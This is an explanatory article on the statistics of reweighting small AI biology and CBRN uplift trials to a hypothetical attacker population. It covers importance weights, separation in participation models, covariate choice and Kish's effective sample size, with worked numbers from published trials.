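# Extreme weights and effective sample size in small AI uplift trials

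## Uplift trials and reweighting them to another population

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures uplift, the change in a person's or team's performance caused by access to an AI system. Researchers recruit volunteers and divide them, usually at random, into groups called arms. One arm works with the AI system, while the control arm typically has only the ordinary internet. Both arms attempt the same tasks, and the difference between their results estimates the uplift relative to the control condition. Many of these trials concern biology, because AI developers and governments worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. Benchmarks, which test the model directly with exam questions, cannot show whether it would, because a beginner may not know how to ask for an answer the model can give, or may be unable to carry it out in the laboratory.

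Risk assessments are about attackers, but researchers can only recruit volunteers such as students and office workers. An analyst who wants a conclusion about attackers therefore has to describe them as a target population, with some assumed mix of education and experience, and use the trial to estimate the effect for that mix. One common method is to reweight the volunteers to match the target population's characteristics, so that those who resemble it count for more in the averages and the others count for less. The resulting effect estimate is called a transported estimate. In a trial of ten people, or even of 150, very few volunteers may resemble the target, and the transported estimate then depends heavily on those few.

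### The published trials and their sizes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers individually randomized 153 novices, 76 to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus mid-2025 large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The primary outcome, which the researchers fixed in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Five people in the internet arm (6.6%) and four in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the sequence.

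Success at one task in that sequence, cell culture, was much more common: 55.3% in the internet arm (42 people) and 68.8% in the AI arm (53 people). The difference was 13.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 28.1, one-sided P = 0.059). Among the 64 people in each arm who kept attending, the gap was wider, at 62.5% against 79.7% (P = 0.025). Randomization protects that comparison less, though, because attendance comes after assignment and may depend on it. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 75 people per arm because they expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish the core sequence. With completion rates near 6%, the trial had too little power, even before any reweighting, to detect sizeable effects on its primary outcome.

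On computer tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of biology problems. This figure comes from two separate cohorts. Ten people from non-STEM backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They switched between AI access and internet only from task to task by a fixed rule, not at random, so the comparison is within each person. Another 47 people, with STEM backgrounds and some Python experience, worked on the long coding problems. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, typically for a single task. The cohort of ten covered six of the eight problem sets. Their many answers improve precision, but an analyst reweighting those six sets by education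 or experience would still have only ten people's backgrounds to work with.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a very small randomized pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers individually randomized ten employees with no wet-lab experience, five to OpenAI's o1 model plus the internet and five to the internet only. Three of the five with AI access completed the three-day procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five controls. The researchers acknowledge that the pilot lacked the power for a significant result. They argue that uplift studies should collect rich descriptions instead of running formal hypothesis tests, partly because people differ so much in aptitude, disposition and motivation. If people differ that much, that is also a reason to doubt any estimate that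 rests on a few heavily weighted participants.

Some researchers assign teams instead of individuals. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization. RAND randomly assigned 15 red-team cells, groups that play the attackers, to plan with the internet alone or with an LLM as well. It found no significant difference in the viability of the plans (p = 0.64), using models from the summer of 2023. The sample size for that comparison is 15, regardless of how many people were in each cell. To reweight the trial to another population, researchers would also have to decide how to describe the education or experience of a team whose members differ, a decision they don't face when they assign individuals.

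AI developers' own trials tend to be small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which covers seven AI companies, lists only one, by Anthropic. It compared groups of 8 to 10 contractors who had up to two days to draft a written plan, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus Claude, Anthropic's model, without its safeguards. The institute's entry describes the trial as controlled but gives no method of assignment. Anthropic has since reported more trials in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes a creative biology uplift trial, and the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes two, on a virology protocol and a catastrophic biology scenario. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, participants in the virology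 trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. This compares two models, so it does not measure uplift over the internet. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of a later model, urged Anthropic to scale up its human-run evaluations.

The one large exception is a trial by Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans in four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Uplift met the study's criteria only in the radiological domain. But each participant worked in only one domain, and within a domain 35 to 49 people planned with the model from the start, while 85 to 92 others wrote the unaided plans that served as the control. The estimate for each domain therefore rests on roughly as many people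 as Hong and colleagues had in their whole trial, and the effect differed by domain.

### Why the volunteers differ from the target

Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem, since patients in drug trials often differ from patients in ordinary clinics. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, trace the difference to how people enter a trial. Investigators write eligibility rules and invite some of the eligible people, and some of those invited agree to take part. Each step can change the mix of people.

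A modeled attacker might be older or better trained than any of the volunteers in these uplift trials, and would presumably care much more about succeeding. Hong and colleagues admitted adults who had sufficient English, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and were free to attend 39 four-hour sessions in one summer. They advertised around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events, and paid by the hour. Their volunteers were about 24 on average, and 81% were undergraduates. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom about 2,000 registered and 527 ended up in the study. The Los Alamos volunteers already worked at a national laboratory.

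Such differences bias the estimate only when they involve an effect modifier. A covariate is a characteristic that researchers record before the trial starts, such as age or education, and it is an effect modifier if the size of the uplift varies with it. If uplift is the same at every age, volunteers can be ten years younger than the target population without biasing the estimate. Whether a covariate is an effect modifier also depends on how uplift is measured. If AI access raises success from 10% to 20% in one group and from 40% to 80% in another, it doubles success in both, but the gains are 10 and 40 percentage points. Uplift here is the difference in success rates, so the covariate that separates the two groups is an effect modifier.

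Education could plausibly modify uplift, though the direction is debatable. Hong and colleagues suggest that people with domain knowledge can recognize a model's wrong answer and ask it a sharper question, which would make uplift grow with training. But well-trained people may also succeed without help, leaving the AI little to add. The trial's exploratory subgroup tests identified no effect modifier, so the case for reweighting by education depends on a suspicion about how uplift varies with education.

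### From frequencies to weights

A weight is the number that sets how much one participant counts in an estimate. For a participant with covariate profile x (a particular combination of characteristics, such as "has a bachelor's degree and no laboratory experience") it is the ratio

w(x) = (share of the target population with profile x) / (share of the trial with profile x).

A profile that is equally common in the trial and the target population has a weight of 1. If a profile makes up 30% of the target population and 10% of the trial, each participant with that profile has a weight of 3.

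With one yes-or-no covariate this is simple division. With five or six covariates most profiles occur once or never, and the analyst has to model the ratio instead of counting. The usual way is to put the trial participants and a sample from the target population into one data set, and to fit a model, often a logistic regression, for the probability p that a person with given covariates is one of the trial participants. The weight is then the inverse of the odds of being in the trial:

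(1 − p) / p.

The two formulas agree up to a constant factor. Suppose the data set contains n trial participants and m members of the target population. The number of target members with profile x is m times that profile's share of the target, and the number of participants with profile x is n times its share of the trial. Dividing the first number by the second gives (1 − p)/p = (m/n) × w(x). The factor m/n is the same for everyone and cancels in the next step. Dahabreh and colleagues also divide each participant's weight by their probability of being assigned to their arm. This probability is one half by design in a trial with even odds, but estimating it from the data instead can make the standard errors smaller.

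The estimate for each arm is a normalized weighted mean. Let Y be a participant's outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then, with sums over the participants in one arm,

weighted success rate = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Dividing each weight by the arm's total gives normalized weights, which sum to one, so each can be read as a percentage of the arm's estimate. The transported estimate is the weighted success rate in the AI arm minus the one in the control arm. Normalizing keeps each success rate between 0 and 1, whereas dividing by the size of the target sample may not. It also makes the estimate less variable. Dahabreh and colleagues simulated trials of about 200 people from a cohort of 2,000, where a strong effect modifier also influenced who took part. Normalizing reduced the variance of the weighted estimate from 4.45 to 1.13 but introduced a small bias of 0.06.

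In the same simulations, weighting made estimates from a 200-person trial less accurate on average, even though every assumption behind the weights held by construction. The true effect in the target population was about 0.9. The unweighted estimate missed it by 0.77 on average, nearly the whole effect, but its variance was only 0.08. Its mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth, which equals squared bias plus variance) was 0.67, compared with 1.13 for the weighted estimate. With 1,000 participants from the same cohort, the weighted estimate was more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.25 compared with 0.45 for the unweighted one. These results come from one artificial setting with strong selection, so they don't establish a general threshold. Still, every trial described above except the Amazon study has fewer than 200 participants.

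Transporting a trial's result to a target population requires sound randomization and a treatment that means the same thing inside and outside the trial. It also requires that people with the same recorded covariates would have the same average outcome under each condition, whether they belong to the trial or the target. No trial data can test this assumption. Finally, people with any covariate profile found in the target must have had some chance of entering the trial.

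Both conditions are hard to justify for attackers. Motivation, money and the need for secrecy could all change how much an AI system helps someone, and if the researchers did not record these factors, weighting participants by education will not adjust for them. Eligibility rules are a separate problem. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and no participant who reported their education had a doctorate. If uplift depends on such training, reweighting cannot make up for the absence of trained people.

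It is also doubtful that the requirement about the treatment still holds. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the chat transcripts from the trial by Hong and colleagues and found that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not make. Reweighting changes the mix of people but not the AI system, so the transported estimate still applies to the mid-2025 models.

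### A running example

The education table that Hong and colleagues publish is enough to show the arithmetic. In the internet arm, 72 of the 76 participants reported their education, and 7 of them were degree-holders, meaning they had at least a bachelor's degree. In the AI arm, 74 of the 77 reported it, and 15 were degree-holders. The example leaves out participants whose education is missing. Suppose that 60% of the target population are degree-holders. This figure is invented for the example and doesn't describe any real group of attackers.

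| | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with education on record | 72 | 74 |
| Degree-holders | 7 (9.7%) | 15 (20.3%) |
| Others | 65 (90.3%) | 59 (79.7%) |
| Weight of a degree-holder, w | 6.17 | 2.96 |
| Weight of each other participant, w | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Normalized weight of a degree-holder | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| Normalized weight of each other participant | 0.6% | 0.7% |

In the internet arm, each degree-holder has a weight of 60% divided by 9.7%, or 6.17, and everyone else has a weight of 40% divided by 90.3%, or 0.44. After normalization, the 7 degree-holders share 60% of the total weight, or 60/7 = 8.6% each, and the other 65 participants share 40%, or about 0.6% each. Without reweighting, each of the 72 participants would have 1.4%. In the AI arm, 15 degree-holders share the 60%, so each has 4.0%.

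The inverse-odds form gives the same result. If we add 1,000 imaginary members of the target, 600 of them with degrees, to the 72 people in the internet arm, the combined set has 607 degree-holders. Seven of them come from the trial, so p is 7/607 and (1 − p)/p is 600/7, or 85.7. For people without degrees, (1 − p)/p is 400/65, or 6.2. The weights in the arm add up to 1,000, and dividing each weight by that total gives 8.6% and 0.6% again.

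The example computes the weights separately within each arm, which matters because degree-holders are twice as common in the AI arm as in the internet arm. Chance could easily have produced this imbalance (the trial's balance test gives P = 0.256). If an analyst instead pooled the arms, in which 22 of 146 participants have degrees, every degree-holder would get a weight of 3.98 and everyone else 0.47. After normalization, degree-holders would make up 48% of the internet arm and 68% of the AI arm, rather than the target 60%, and the comparison between the arms would mix the effect of AI access with a difference in education. Separate weights bring both arms to 60%. The formula of Dahabreh and colleagues gives the same weights if the analyst replaces the design's assignment probability of one half with probabilities estimated separately for each education level (7 of the 22 degree-holders,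 for example, went to the internet arm).

However, reweighting only moves the imbalance from the averages into the weights. A degree-holder counts about 14 times as much as a participant without a degree in the internet (control) arm, and about 6 times as much in the AI arm. The two arms therefore differ in effective sample size, the number of equally weighted participants that would give the same precision. In the control arm, seven degree-holders out of 72 participants carry 60% of the weight. The published tables report education and task success separately, so they are enough to calculate these weights but not to determine how many of the seven succeeded.

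## Why weights become extreme in small trials

Degree-holders carry so much weight in the running example partly because their share of the invented target population is four times their share of the trial (60% compared with 15%). Chance increased their weights further in the internet arm, which received only 7 of the trial's 22 degree-holders. An analyst with more covariates would also have to estimate the weights with a model, and errors in that model can produce extreme weights too.

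### Real differences between trial and target

Take one covariate that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) both among the recruits and in the target population, with the same spread but a different average. Let x be a person's distance from the recruits' average in standard deviations, and let d be the target population's average on the same scale. The weight is the ratio of the two curves at x:

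w(x) = exp(−(x − d)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(dx − d²/2).

If d is positive, the weight grows exponentially with x, so the few recruits at the far end count the most. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. As a fraction of the actual sample, it tends in a large trial to 1 divided by the average squared weight, because the weights themselves average 1 over the recruits. The squared weight is exp(2dx − d²). Over a standard normal distribution exp(tx) averages exp(t²/2), so with t = 2d the average squared weight is

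exp(2d²) × exp(−d²) = exp(d²).

The usable fraction of the sample therefore tends to exp(−d²).

| Shift d | Weight of a recruit 2 SD below the recruits' average | Weight of a recruit 2 SD above it | Usable fraction | Out of 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 2.4 | 78% | 31 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 4.5 | 37% | 15 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 6.5 | 11% | 4 |

Hong and colleagues' volunteers were about 24 years old on average. If their ages had a standard deviation of four years (an assumed figure), weighting them to match a target population with an average age of 26 would reduce the effective sample size from 40 to 31. If the target population's average age were 30, the effective sample size would be only 4.

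These figures are limits for large trials, and a real sample of 40 will often look better than the last row of the table. With d = 1.5, the average squared weight depends mostly on people around x = 3, and a trial of 40 will rarely include any. Without them, the calculated effective sample size is usually above 4, but the recruits represent the target population no better. Half of that population lies above x = 1.5, where we can expect fewer than 3 of the 40 recruits. The figures also assume that the recruits and the target population have equal variance. If the target's variance is at least twice the recruits', the average squared weight is infinite and the usable fraction of the sample tends to zero as the trial grows, even when the averages are equal.

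With several independent covariates, a person's weight is the product of the weights for each covariate. The average squared weight is then exp(d₁² + d₂² + ...), so the usable fractions multiply too. Four shifts of 0.5 give an exponent of 4 × 0.25 = 1, the same as a single shift of 1. An analyst who compares the trial with the target one characteristic at a time may see four modest differences and miss that the effective sample size is only 37% of the actual one.

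If the covariates are correlated, the direction of the shifts also matters. Suppose age and education have a correlation of 0.8 in both populations, and the target differs from the trial by half a standard deviation on each. If the target is older and better educated, the exponent is 2 × 0.25/(1 + 0.8) = 0.28, and the effective sample size is about 30 out of 40. If it is older but less educated, the exponent is 2 × 0.25/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5, and the effective sample size is about 3. The averages differ by the same amounts in both cases, but the second target consists largely of people whose combination of age and education is rare in the trial.

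### Chance in small arms

Even when recruits come from a suitable population, a small arm may contain too few people with a given profile. If 10% of potential recruits have that profile, an arm of 30 has a chance of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of containing none of them, and an arm of 20 has a chance of about 12%.

Low counts are more common than counts of zero, and they produce large weights. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to the number of people in the arm with the same profile, so if an arm has one such person when five would have been equally plausible, that person's weight is five times larger. The next table assumes that the profile makes up 30% of the target population and the arm has 30 people.

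| People with the profile | Probability | Weight of each, w | Share of the arm's estimate, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | none | none |
| 1 | 14% | 9.0 | 30% |
| 3 | 24% | 3.0 | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.8 | 6% |

In about one trial arm in seven, a single person would determine 30% of the estimated success rate, even though an arm is expected to include three such people. The same kind of chance variation explains why a degree-holder's weight in the running example is 6.17 in one arm and 2.96 in the other.

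Each added covariate makes the cells smaller. Five yes-or-no covariates define 32 cells, and six define 64. In an arm of 75 people, an average of about 3 cells would be empty with five covariates and about 20 with six. These figures assume that people are equally likely to fall in every cell, which is the most favorable case.

Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*, worked out what empty profiles do to the estimate when every covariate is categorical (RCT stands for randomized controlled trial). They consider weights that come from counting how many people have each profile, with the total divided by the trial's size rather than by the sum of the weights. A profile that is absent from the trial then contributes nothing, and the estimate has a bias of

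−Σ p_T(x) (1 − p_R(x))ⁿ τ(x).

Here p_T(x) is the profile's share of the target population, p_R(x) is its share of the population the trial recruits from, τ(x) is the average effect for people with that profile, and n is the trial size. The middle factor is the probability that the trial contains nobody with the profile. If the effect has the same sign for everyone, the bias pulls the estimate toward zero.

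For example, suppose a trial has 60 people, and a profile with an uplift of 40 percentage points makes up 2% of recruits and 20% of the target population. The profile is absent from about 30% of such trials, which adds 0.2 × 0.30 × 40, or about 2.4 points, to the bias. That is an average over many trials, and any single trial either includes the profile or misses 8 points of uplift. Normalized weights, like those in the running example, instead spread the missing profile's share over everyone else, which causes a different error unless the missing people would have had the same average outcomes as the rest.

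The probability of an empty profile shrinks exponentially with n, so a large trial is unlikely to miss a profile unless it is very rare. But large trials can still have gaps when the profiles are detailed. Colnet and colleagues also matched a 12,737-patient trial of a head-injury treatment to a French registry of trauma patients on six covariates. They report that the trial contained only 192 of the registry's 586 profiles. They also report that removing the unmatched patients took out only 231 of 8,289 people, which is hard to reconcile with the first count because each of the 394 missing profiles must have had at least one patient. The unmatched patients may be a small part of the registry, but they had no counterpart in a trial more than 80 times the size of Hong and colleagues'.

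### The trial's size and the target sample's size

The same analysis gives the variance of the reweighted estimate. For a large trial and a target population whose shares the analyst knows exactly, Colnet and colleagues find that it approaches

(1/n) Σ [p_T(x)² / p_R(x)] V(x),

where V(x) measures how variable the effect estimate is among people with profile x. If V(x) is the same for every profile, the sum of p_T²/p_R is the factor by which weighting inflates the variance, and exp(d²) is its counterpart for a shifted normal covariate. A profile costs a great deal when it is common in the target and rare in the trial, because its share of the target enters squared.

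In small trials, the variance is somewhat larger than this formula implies, because it depends on the average of 1 divided by the count, which is larger than 1 divided by the average count. For a profile held by 10% of recruits in a sample of 30, the first is about 23% larger than the second. Colnet and colleagues prove a bound for trials of any size that is roughly twice the large-sample figure, plus a term for profiles with no recruits.

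If the analyst has only a sample of m people from the target population, the variance grows by approximately the variance of τ(x) across that population divided by m. If uplift is 40 points for 30% of the target population and 10 points for the rest, a target sample of 1,000 people adds about ±0.9 points of uncertainty (at the 95% level), and a sample of 50 adds about ±3.8. The unweighted cell-culture result of Hong and colleagues already has an uncertainty of about ±15 points. For trials of this size, more data on the target population reduces uncertainty only slightly, and it has no effect on the bias from empty profiles, which depends only on the trial. The size of the target sample matters more than the size of the trial only when the target sample is much smaller. In one simulation by Colnet and colleagues with a target sample of 50, enlarging the trial eventually stopped reducing the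 variance.

An analyst who assumes the make-up of a population of attackers, rather than estimating it from a sample, avoids the sampling term in the variance. The assumed shares may still be wrong, and no variance formula accounts for that error.

Large weights do not always make an estimate noisier, because V(x) can differ between profiles. Colnet and colleagues simulated outcomes for patients from the head-injury trial and gave those treated early larger weights and less variable outcomes. The reweighted estimate had about the same variance as the unweighted one. Something similar could happen in an uplift trial. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% but 0.05 at 95%, so large weights add less variance if the people who have them nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. With only seven degree-holders in an arm, though, it would be hard to tell whether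 they do.

### Errors in the fitted participation model

When the analyst computes weights as (1 − p)/p, where p is the fitted probability of being in the trial, errors in p change the weights most when p is small. If the true value is 0.50 and the model estimates 0.49, the weight rises from 1 to 1.04. If the true value is 0.02 and the model estimates 0.01, the same error raises the weight from 49 to 99.

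A small trial cannot estimate such probabilities precisely. Logistic regression estimates the log-odds of p, and the weight is the exponential of minus the log-odds, so any error in the log-odds multiplies the weight. If only two participants have a certain profile but many target members do, the standard error of the log-odds is about √(1/2), or 0.71. The 95% interval then runs from a quarter of the fitted weight to four times as much. A model that assumes a simple relationship across profiles, such as a straight line in age, gives a narrower interval, but the line may be wrong where there are few participants to reveal the error.

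Logistic regression fails more completely under separation, which occurs when a covariate or combination of covariates perfectly divides the participants from the target sample. Suppose every participant is under 30 and everyone in the target sample is over 35. A curve that falls from 1 to 0 between those ages fits the data well, and a steeper curve always fits better, so the likelihood has no maximum at any finite slope. The software increases the slope until it meets a stopping rule, then reports the last value, sometimes with a warning.

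The weights then depend on where the software stopped. If the log-odds of being in the trial fall by b for each year of age, a participant's weight is exp(b) times that of someone a year younger. This ratio is 2.7 when b = 1 and 20 when b = 3. As b grows, the normalized weight of the oldest participant in each arm approaches 100%. All the raw weights are close to zero, so an analyst who checks only for large raw weights will miss the problem.

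Separation can also affect just one category, and the resulting weights may look harmless. In the running example, none of the 146 participants with education on record has a doctorate. Suppose the target were instead 1,000 people, 200 of whom have doctorates. A model with an indicator for doctorates would push the estimated probability of participation for those 200 toward zero. This would imply an enormous weight for any participant with a doctorate, but there is no such participant to receive it. In the simplest model, with no other covariates, each participant gets a weight of 800/146, or about 5.5. These weights are equal, but they represent only the 800 people without doctorates.

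Dahabreh and colleagues suggest a check that would catch both cases. The analyst adds up the fitted inverse odds over all trial participants and divides by the number of people in the target sample. The result should be close to 1. Here it is 800/1,000, or 0.8, because a fifth of the target has no counterpart in the trial. In the age example it would be close to zero. A value far from 1 can also mean that the model has the wrong form, so the check detects a problem without identifying its cause.

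### Estimated treatment weights

If everyone has a one-half probability of assignment to an arm, dividing by that probability doesn't change the normalized weights. If the analyst instead estimates the probability from the covariates, the estimate differs between people, and the weight becomes a product of two estimates.

In the running example, the second factor changes the weights considerably. With the pooled participation weights and a probability of one half for each arm, a degree-holder counts 8.5 times as much as a participant without a degree in either arm. The estimated probability of being in the internet arm is 7/22, or 0.32, for degree-holders and 65/124, or 0.52, for everyone else. Dividing by these estimates instead of one half raises the ratio to about 14 in the internet arm, and the corresponding division lowers it to about 6 in the AI arm.

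This corrects a real imbalance in education, which is useful in a large trial. Colnet and colleagues prove that estimating the assignment probability separately for each profile lowers the large-sample variance or leaves it unchanged, and they saw a clear gain in simulated trials of 150 people with a single yes-or-no covariate.

The same step can fail for rarer profiles. If 4 of 60 participants have some profile and only one of them is in the control arm, that person's participation weight is multiplied by 4 rather than 2. If assignment is by independent coin tosses, all four will land in the same arm one time in eight, leaving nobody with that profile in the other arm. The exact bias formula therefore depends on whether each arm, rather than the trial as a whole, contains the profile. For a profile held by 10% of recruits and a trial of 60, the probability that the whole trial lacks it is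 0.9⁶⁰, or 0.2%, while the probability that a particular arm lacks it is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A logistic model for assignment with many covariates can fail in the same way, because in a small trial some combination of covariates may separate the two arms even though the researchers assigned people at random.

### Which covariates to include

Every covariate used in the weights can make them more extreme, and the choice of covariates is what an analyst controls most directly. The analyst has to include covariates that both modify the effect and differ between the trial and the target, because leaving one out biases the estimate. Colnet and colleagues examine what happens when an analyst adds other covariates.

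Consider first a covariate that differs between the two populations but does not modify the effect. If it is independent of the covariates already in the weights, adding it multiplies the large-sample variance by

Σ p_T(v)² / p_R(v),

with the sum over the covariate's values v. This factor is never below 1, and it grows with the size of the shift. (The exact result also requires outcomes to be equally variable at each value of the covariate.) Education in the running example has shares of 15% and 85% in the trial as a whole, and 60% and 40% in the target. The factor is 0.60²/0.15 + 0.40²/0.85, or about 2.6. If education does not modify uplift, an analyst who weights by it makes the estimate 2.6 times as variable and removes no bias.

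Leaving out a covariate that modifies the effect but has the same distribution in both populations causes no bias, but including it in the weights lowers the large-sample variance. Suppose that AI access helps fast typists much more than slow typists, and that both groups are as common in the trial as in the target population. If the AI arm receives too many fast typists by chance, the unadjusted estimate will be too high. Weights that include typing speed correct this imbalance, and they stay close to 1 because the two populations have the same mix of typists.

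Both results appeared in simulations based on the head-injury data. The variance rose after adding an injury-severity score that differed between the populations but did not modify the simulated effect. It fell after adding an artificial five-level effect modifier that had the same distribution in both populations. But these simulated trials had 3,000 patients. In an arm of 75, an extra covariate with five levels splits every existing profile into five, and the harm from empty cells could easily outweigh the benefit of the correction.

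Nobody knows which covariates modify uplift. Hong and colleagues tested several on the cell-culture task and found no significant modification by nonverbal reasoning (P = 0.90), prior biology experience (P = 0.27) or prior experience with LLMs (P = 0.12). A trial of 153 people could easily miss a substantial difference, so these results are weak grounds for leaving a covariate out of the weighting. In *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018) recommend treating a doubtful covariate as a modifier, because trials usually lack the power to determine whether it is one. Colnet and colleagues observe that applied researchers tend to include almost every available covariate for fear of missing a modifier, and advise subject experts to select a limited number.

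Nguyen and colleagues' advice is for a regression model of the outcome, where an unnecessary term does not create an extreme weight. Applying it to weights can sharply reduce a small trial's effective sample size. If the target differed from Hong and colleagues' volunteers by half a standard deviation on each of those three covariates, and the covariates were independent and normally distributed, weighting on all of them would reduce the AI arm's effective sample size from 77 to about 36. With a full standard deviation on each, it would fall to about 4. For weights in a trial this small, the advice to select a few covariates seems better, provided that the analyst chooses them for substantive reasons and before seeing the outcomes.

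### Rare profiles and impossible ones

A profile can be missing from a trial because it is rare among the recruits or because the trial's rules exclude it, and the data look the same in both cases. In Hong and colleagues' trial, a person with a doctorate in an unrelated field could have enrolled, but none of the 146 participants reported a doctorate. That result is compatible with doctorate-holders making up as much as 2% of the people such recruitment reaches. A larger trial, or one that advertised to them, would probably include some. Their weights would be large and the estimate imprecise, but it would include evidence about people like them.

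Someone with a year of cell culture experience could not have enrolled, because the limit was two weeks. For that profile, p_R(x) is zero and the ratio p_T(x)/p_R(x) is undefined. A trial of any size with this limit would include no one with that profile. Nguyen and colleagues point out that analysts can check for such gaps only in modifiers recorded in both the trial and the target.

A fitted model can obscure the absence of experienced participants from a trial. If an analyst enters laboratory experience as a number of days, logistic regression will produce a weight for every participant and give the largest weights to those closest to the two-week limit. These participants then stand in for people with years of training. But no set of positive weights can raise the trial's average experience above two weeks, because a weighted average never exceeds the largest value in it.

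Dahabreh and colleagues advise applying the trial's eligibility rules to the target sample. The estimate then describes only the eligible part of the target, here attackers with almost no relevant laboratory experience. To include more experienced attackers, an analyst must either assume that this experience does not modify the effect after adjustment for the recorded covariates, or extrapolate with an outcome model.

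Without such an assumption, one can conclude very little about uplift in the whole target. Suppose that 40% of the modeled attackers have more than two weeks of experience, and that the transported estimate for the other 60% is an uplift of 10 percentage points. Uplift among the experienced 40% could lie anywhere from −100 to 100 points, so even if the estimate for the other 60% were exact, uplift in the whole target could lie anywhere from −34 to 46 points.

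## What effective sample size measures and misses

Effective sample size (ESS) is the usual summary of how much precision an estimate loses because of weighting. Statisticians often name the standard formula after Leslie Kish, who worked on survey sampling. The formula uses only the weights, so an analyst can calculate ESS before seeing any outcomes. But ESS can mislead, because the precision of an estimate also depends on the outcomes and on who is in the sample.

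### Kish's formula

Suppose the n participants in an arm have fixed weights w₁ to wₙ, and their outcomes are independent with the same variance σ². The estimate is the weighted mean, Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Multiplying an outcome by a constant multiplies its variance by the constant squared, and the variances of independent outcomes add up. The weighted mean therefore has variance

σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)².

An ordinary average of k participants has variance σ²/k. Setting the two variances equal and solving for k gives Kish's formula:

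ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

When the weights are normalized to sum to 1, the effective sample size (ESS) is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of participants, n, if everyone has the same weight, and 1 if one person has all the weight.

An equivalent version uses the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The average squared weight is the squared mean plus the variance, which is the squared mean times (1 + CV²). So Σ wᵢ² is n × mean² × (1 + CV²), while (Σ wᵢ)² is n² × mean², and

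ESS = n / (1 + CV²).

The denominator, 1 + CV², is the design effect, the factor by which unequal weights inflate the variance. If the standard deviation of the weights equals their mean, the design effect is 2 and the effective sample size is half the actual sample size.

The derivation treats the weights as known constants and assumes that outcomes are unrelated to the weights and equally variable at every weight. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, call this derivation illustrative but far from realistic for importance sampling, which simulates draws from a convenient distribution and weights them to represent another. Reweighting a trial does the same with people instead of simulated draws. In both cases, the weights depend on characteristics that usually affect the outcome too.

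### The running example, arm by arm

If m people share a fraction s of an arm's weight equally, each has a normalized weight of s/m, and their squared weights add up to s²/m. In the running example, degree-holders have 60% of the weight in each arm and everyone else has 40%.

| | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 72 | 74 |
| Degree-holders' squared weights | 0.60²/7 = 0.0514 | 0.60²/15 = 0.0240 |
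| Others' squared weights | 0.40²/65 = 0.0025 | 0.40²/59 = 0.0027 |
| ESS | 18.6 | 37.4 |
| Design effect | 3.9 | 2.0 |

The seven degree-holders account for 95% of the internet arm's sum of squared weights, so recruiting more people without degrees would barely raise the ESS. Doubling their number from 65 to 130 would raise it from 18.6 to 19.0, while adding one more degree-holder would raise it to 21.1.

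To see what this means for an uplift estimate, suppose the weighted success rates in cell culture happened to equal the rates that Hong and colleagues published, 55.3% and 68.8%. The 95% margin on the difference is approximately

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With the actual arm sizes of 76 and 77, the margin of error on the uplift is ±15 percentage points. With the effective sample sizes of 18.6 and 37.4, it is ±27, so the interval around the estimated uplift of 13.6 points would run from about −13 to 41. The calculation only indicates the loss of precision, because the published tables do not show how weighting would change the success rates.

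The internet (control) arm contributes about 70% of the variance behind that margin. After reweighting, the trial measures the difference about as precisely as an unweighted trial with 25 people in each arm. It is better to report each arm's effective sample size separately, because their sum, 56, slightly overstates the precision and hides how low the control arm's is.

### Teams

If researchers assign teams and score each team once, the formula applies to teams. In an arm with 12 teams, if 2 of them represent half of the target population, each of those 2 has a normalized weight of 25% and each of the other 10 has 5%. The squared weights add up to 2 × 0.0625 + 10 × 0.0025 = 0.15, so the ESS is 1/0.15, or about 6.7 teams. The number of members in each team doesn't affect this result.

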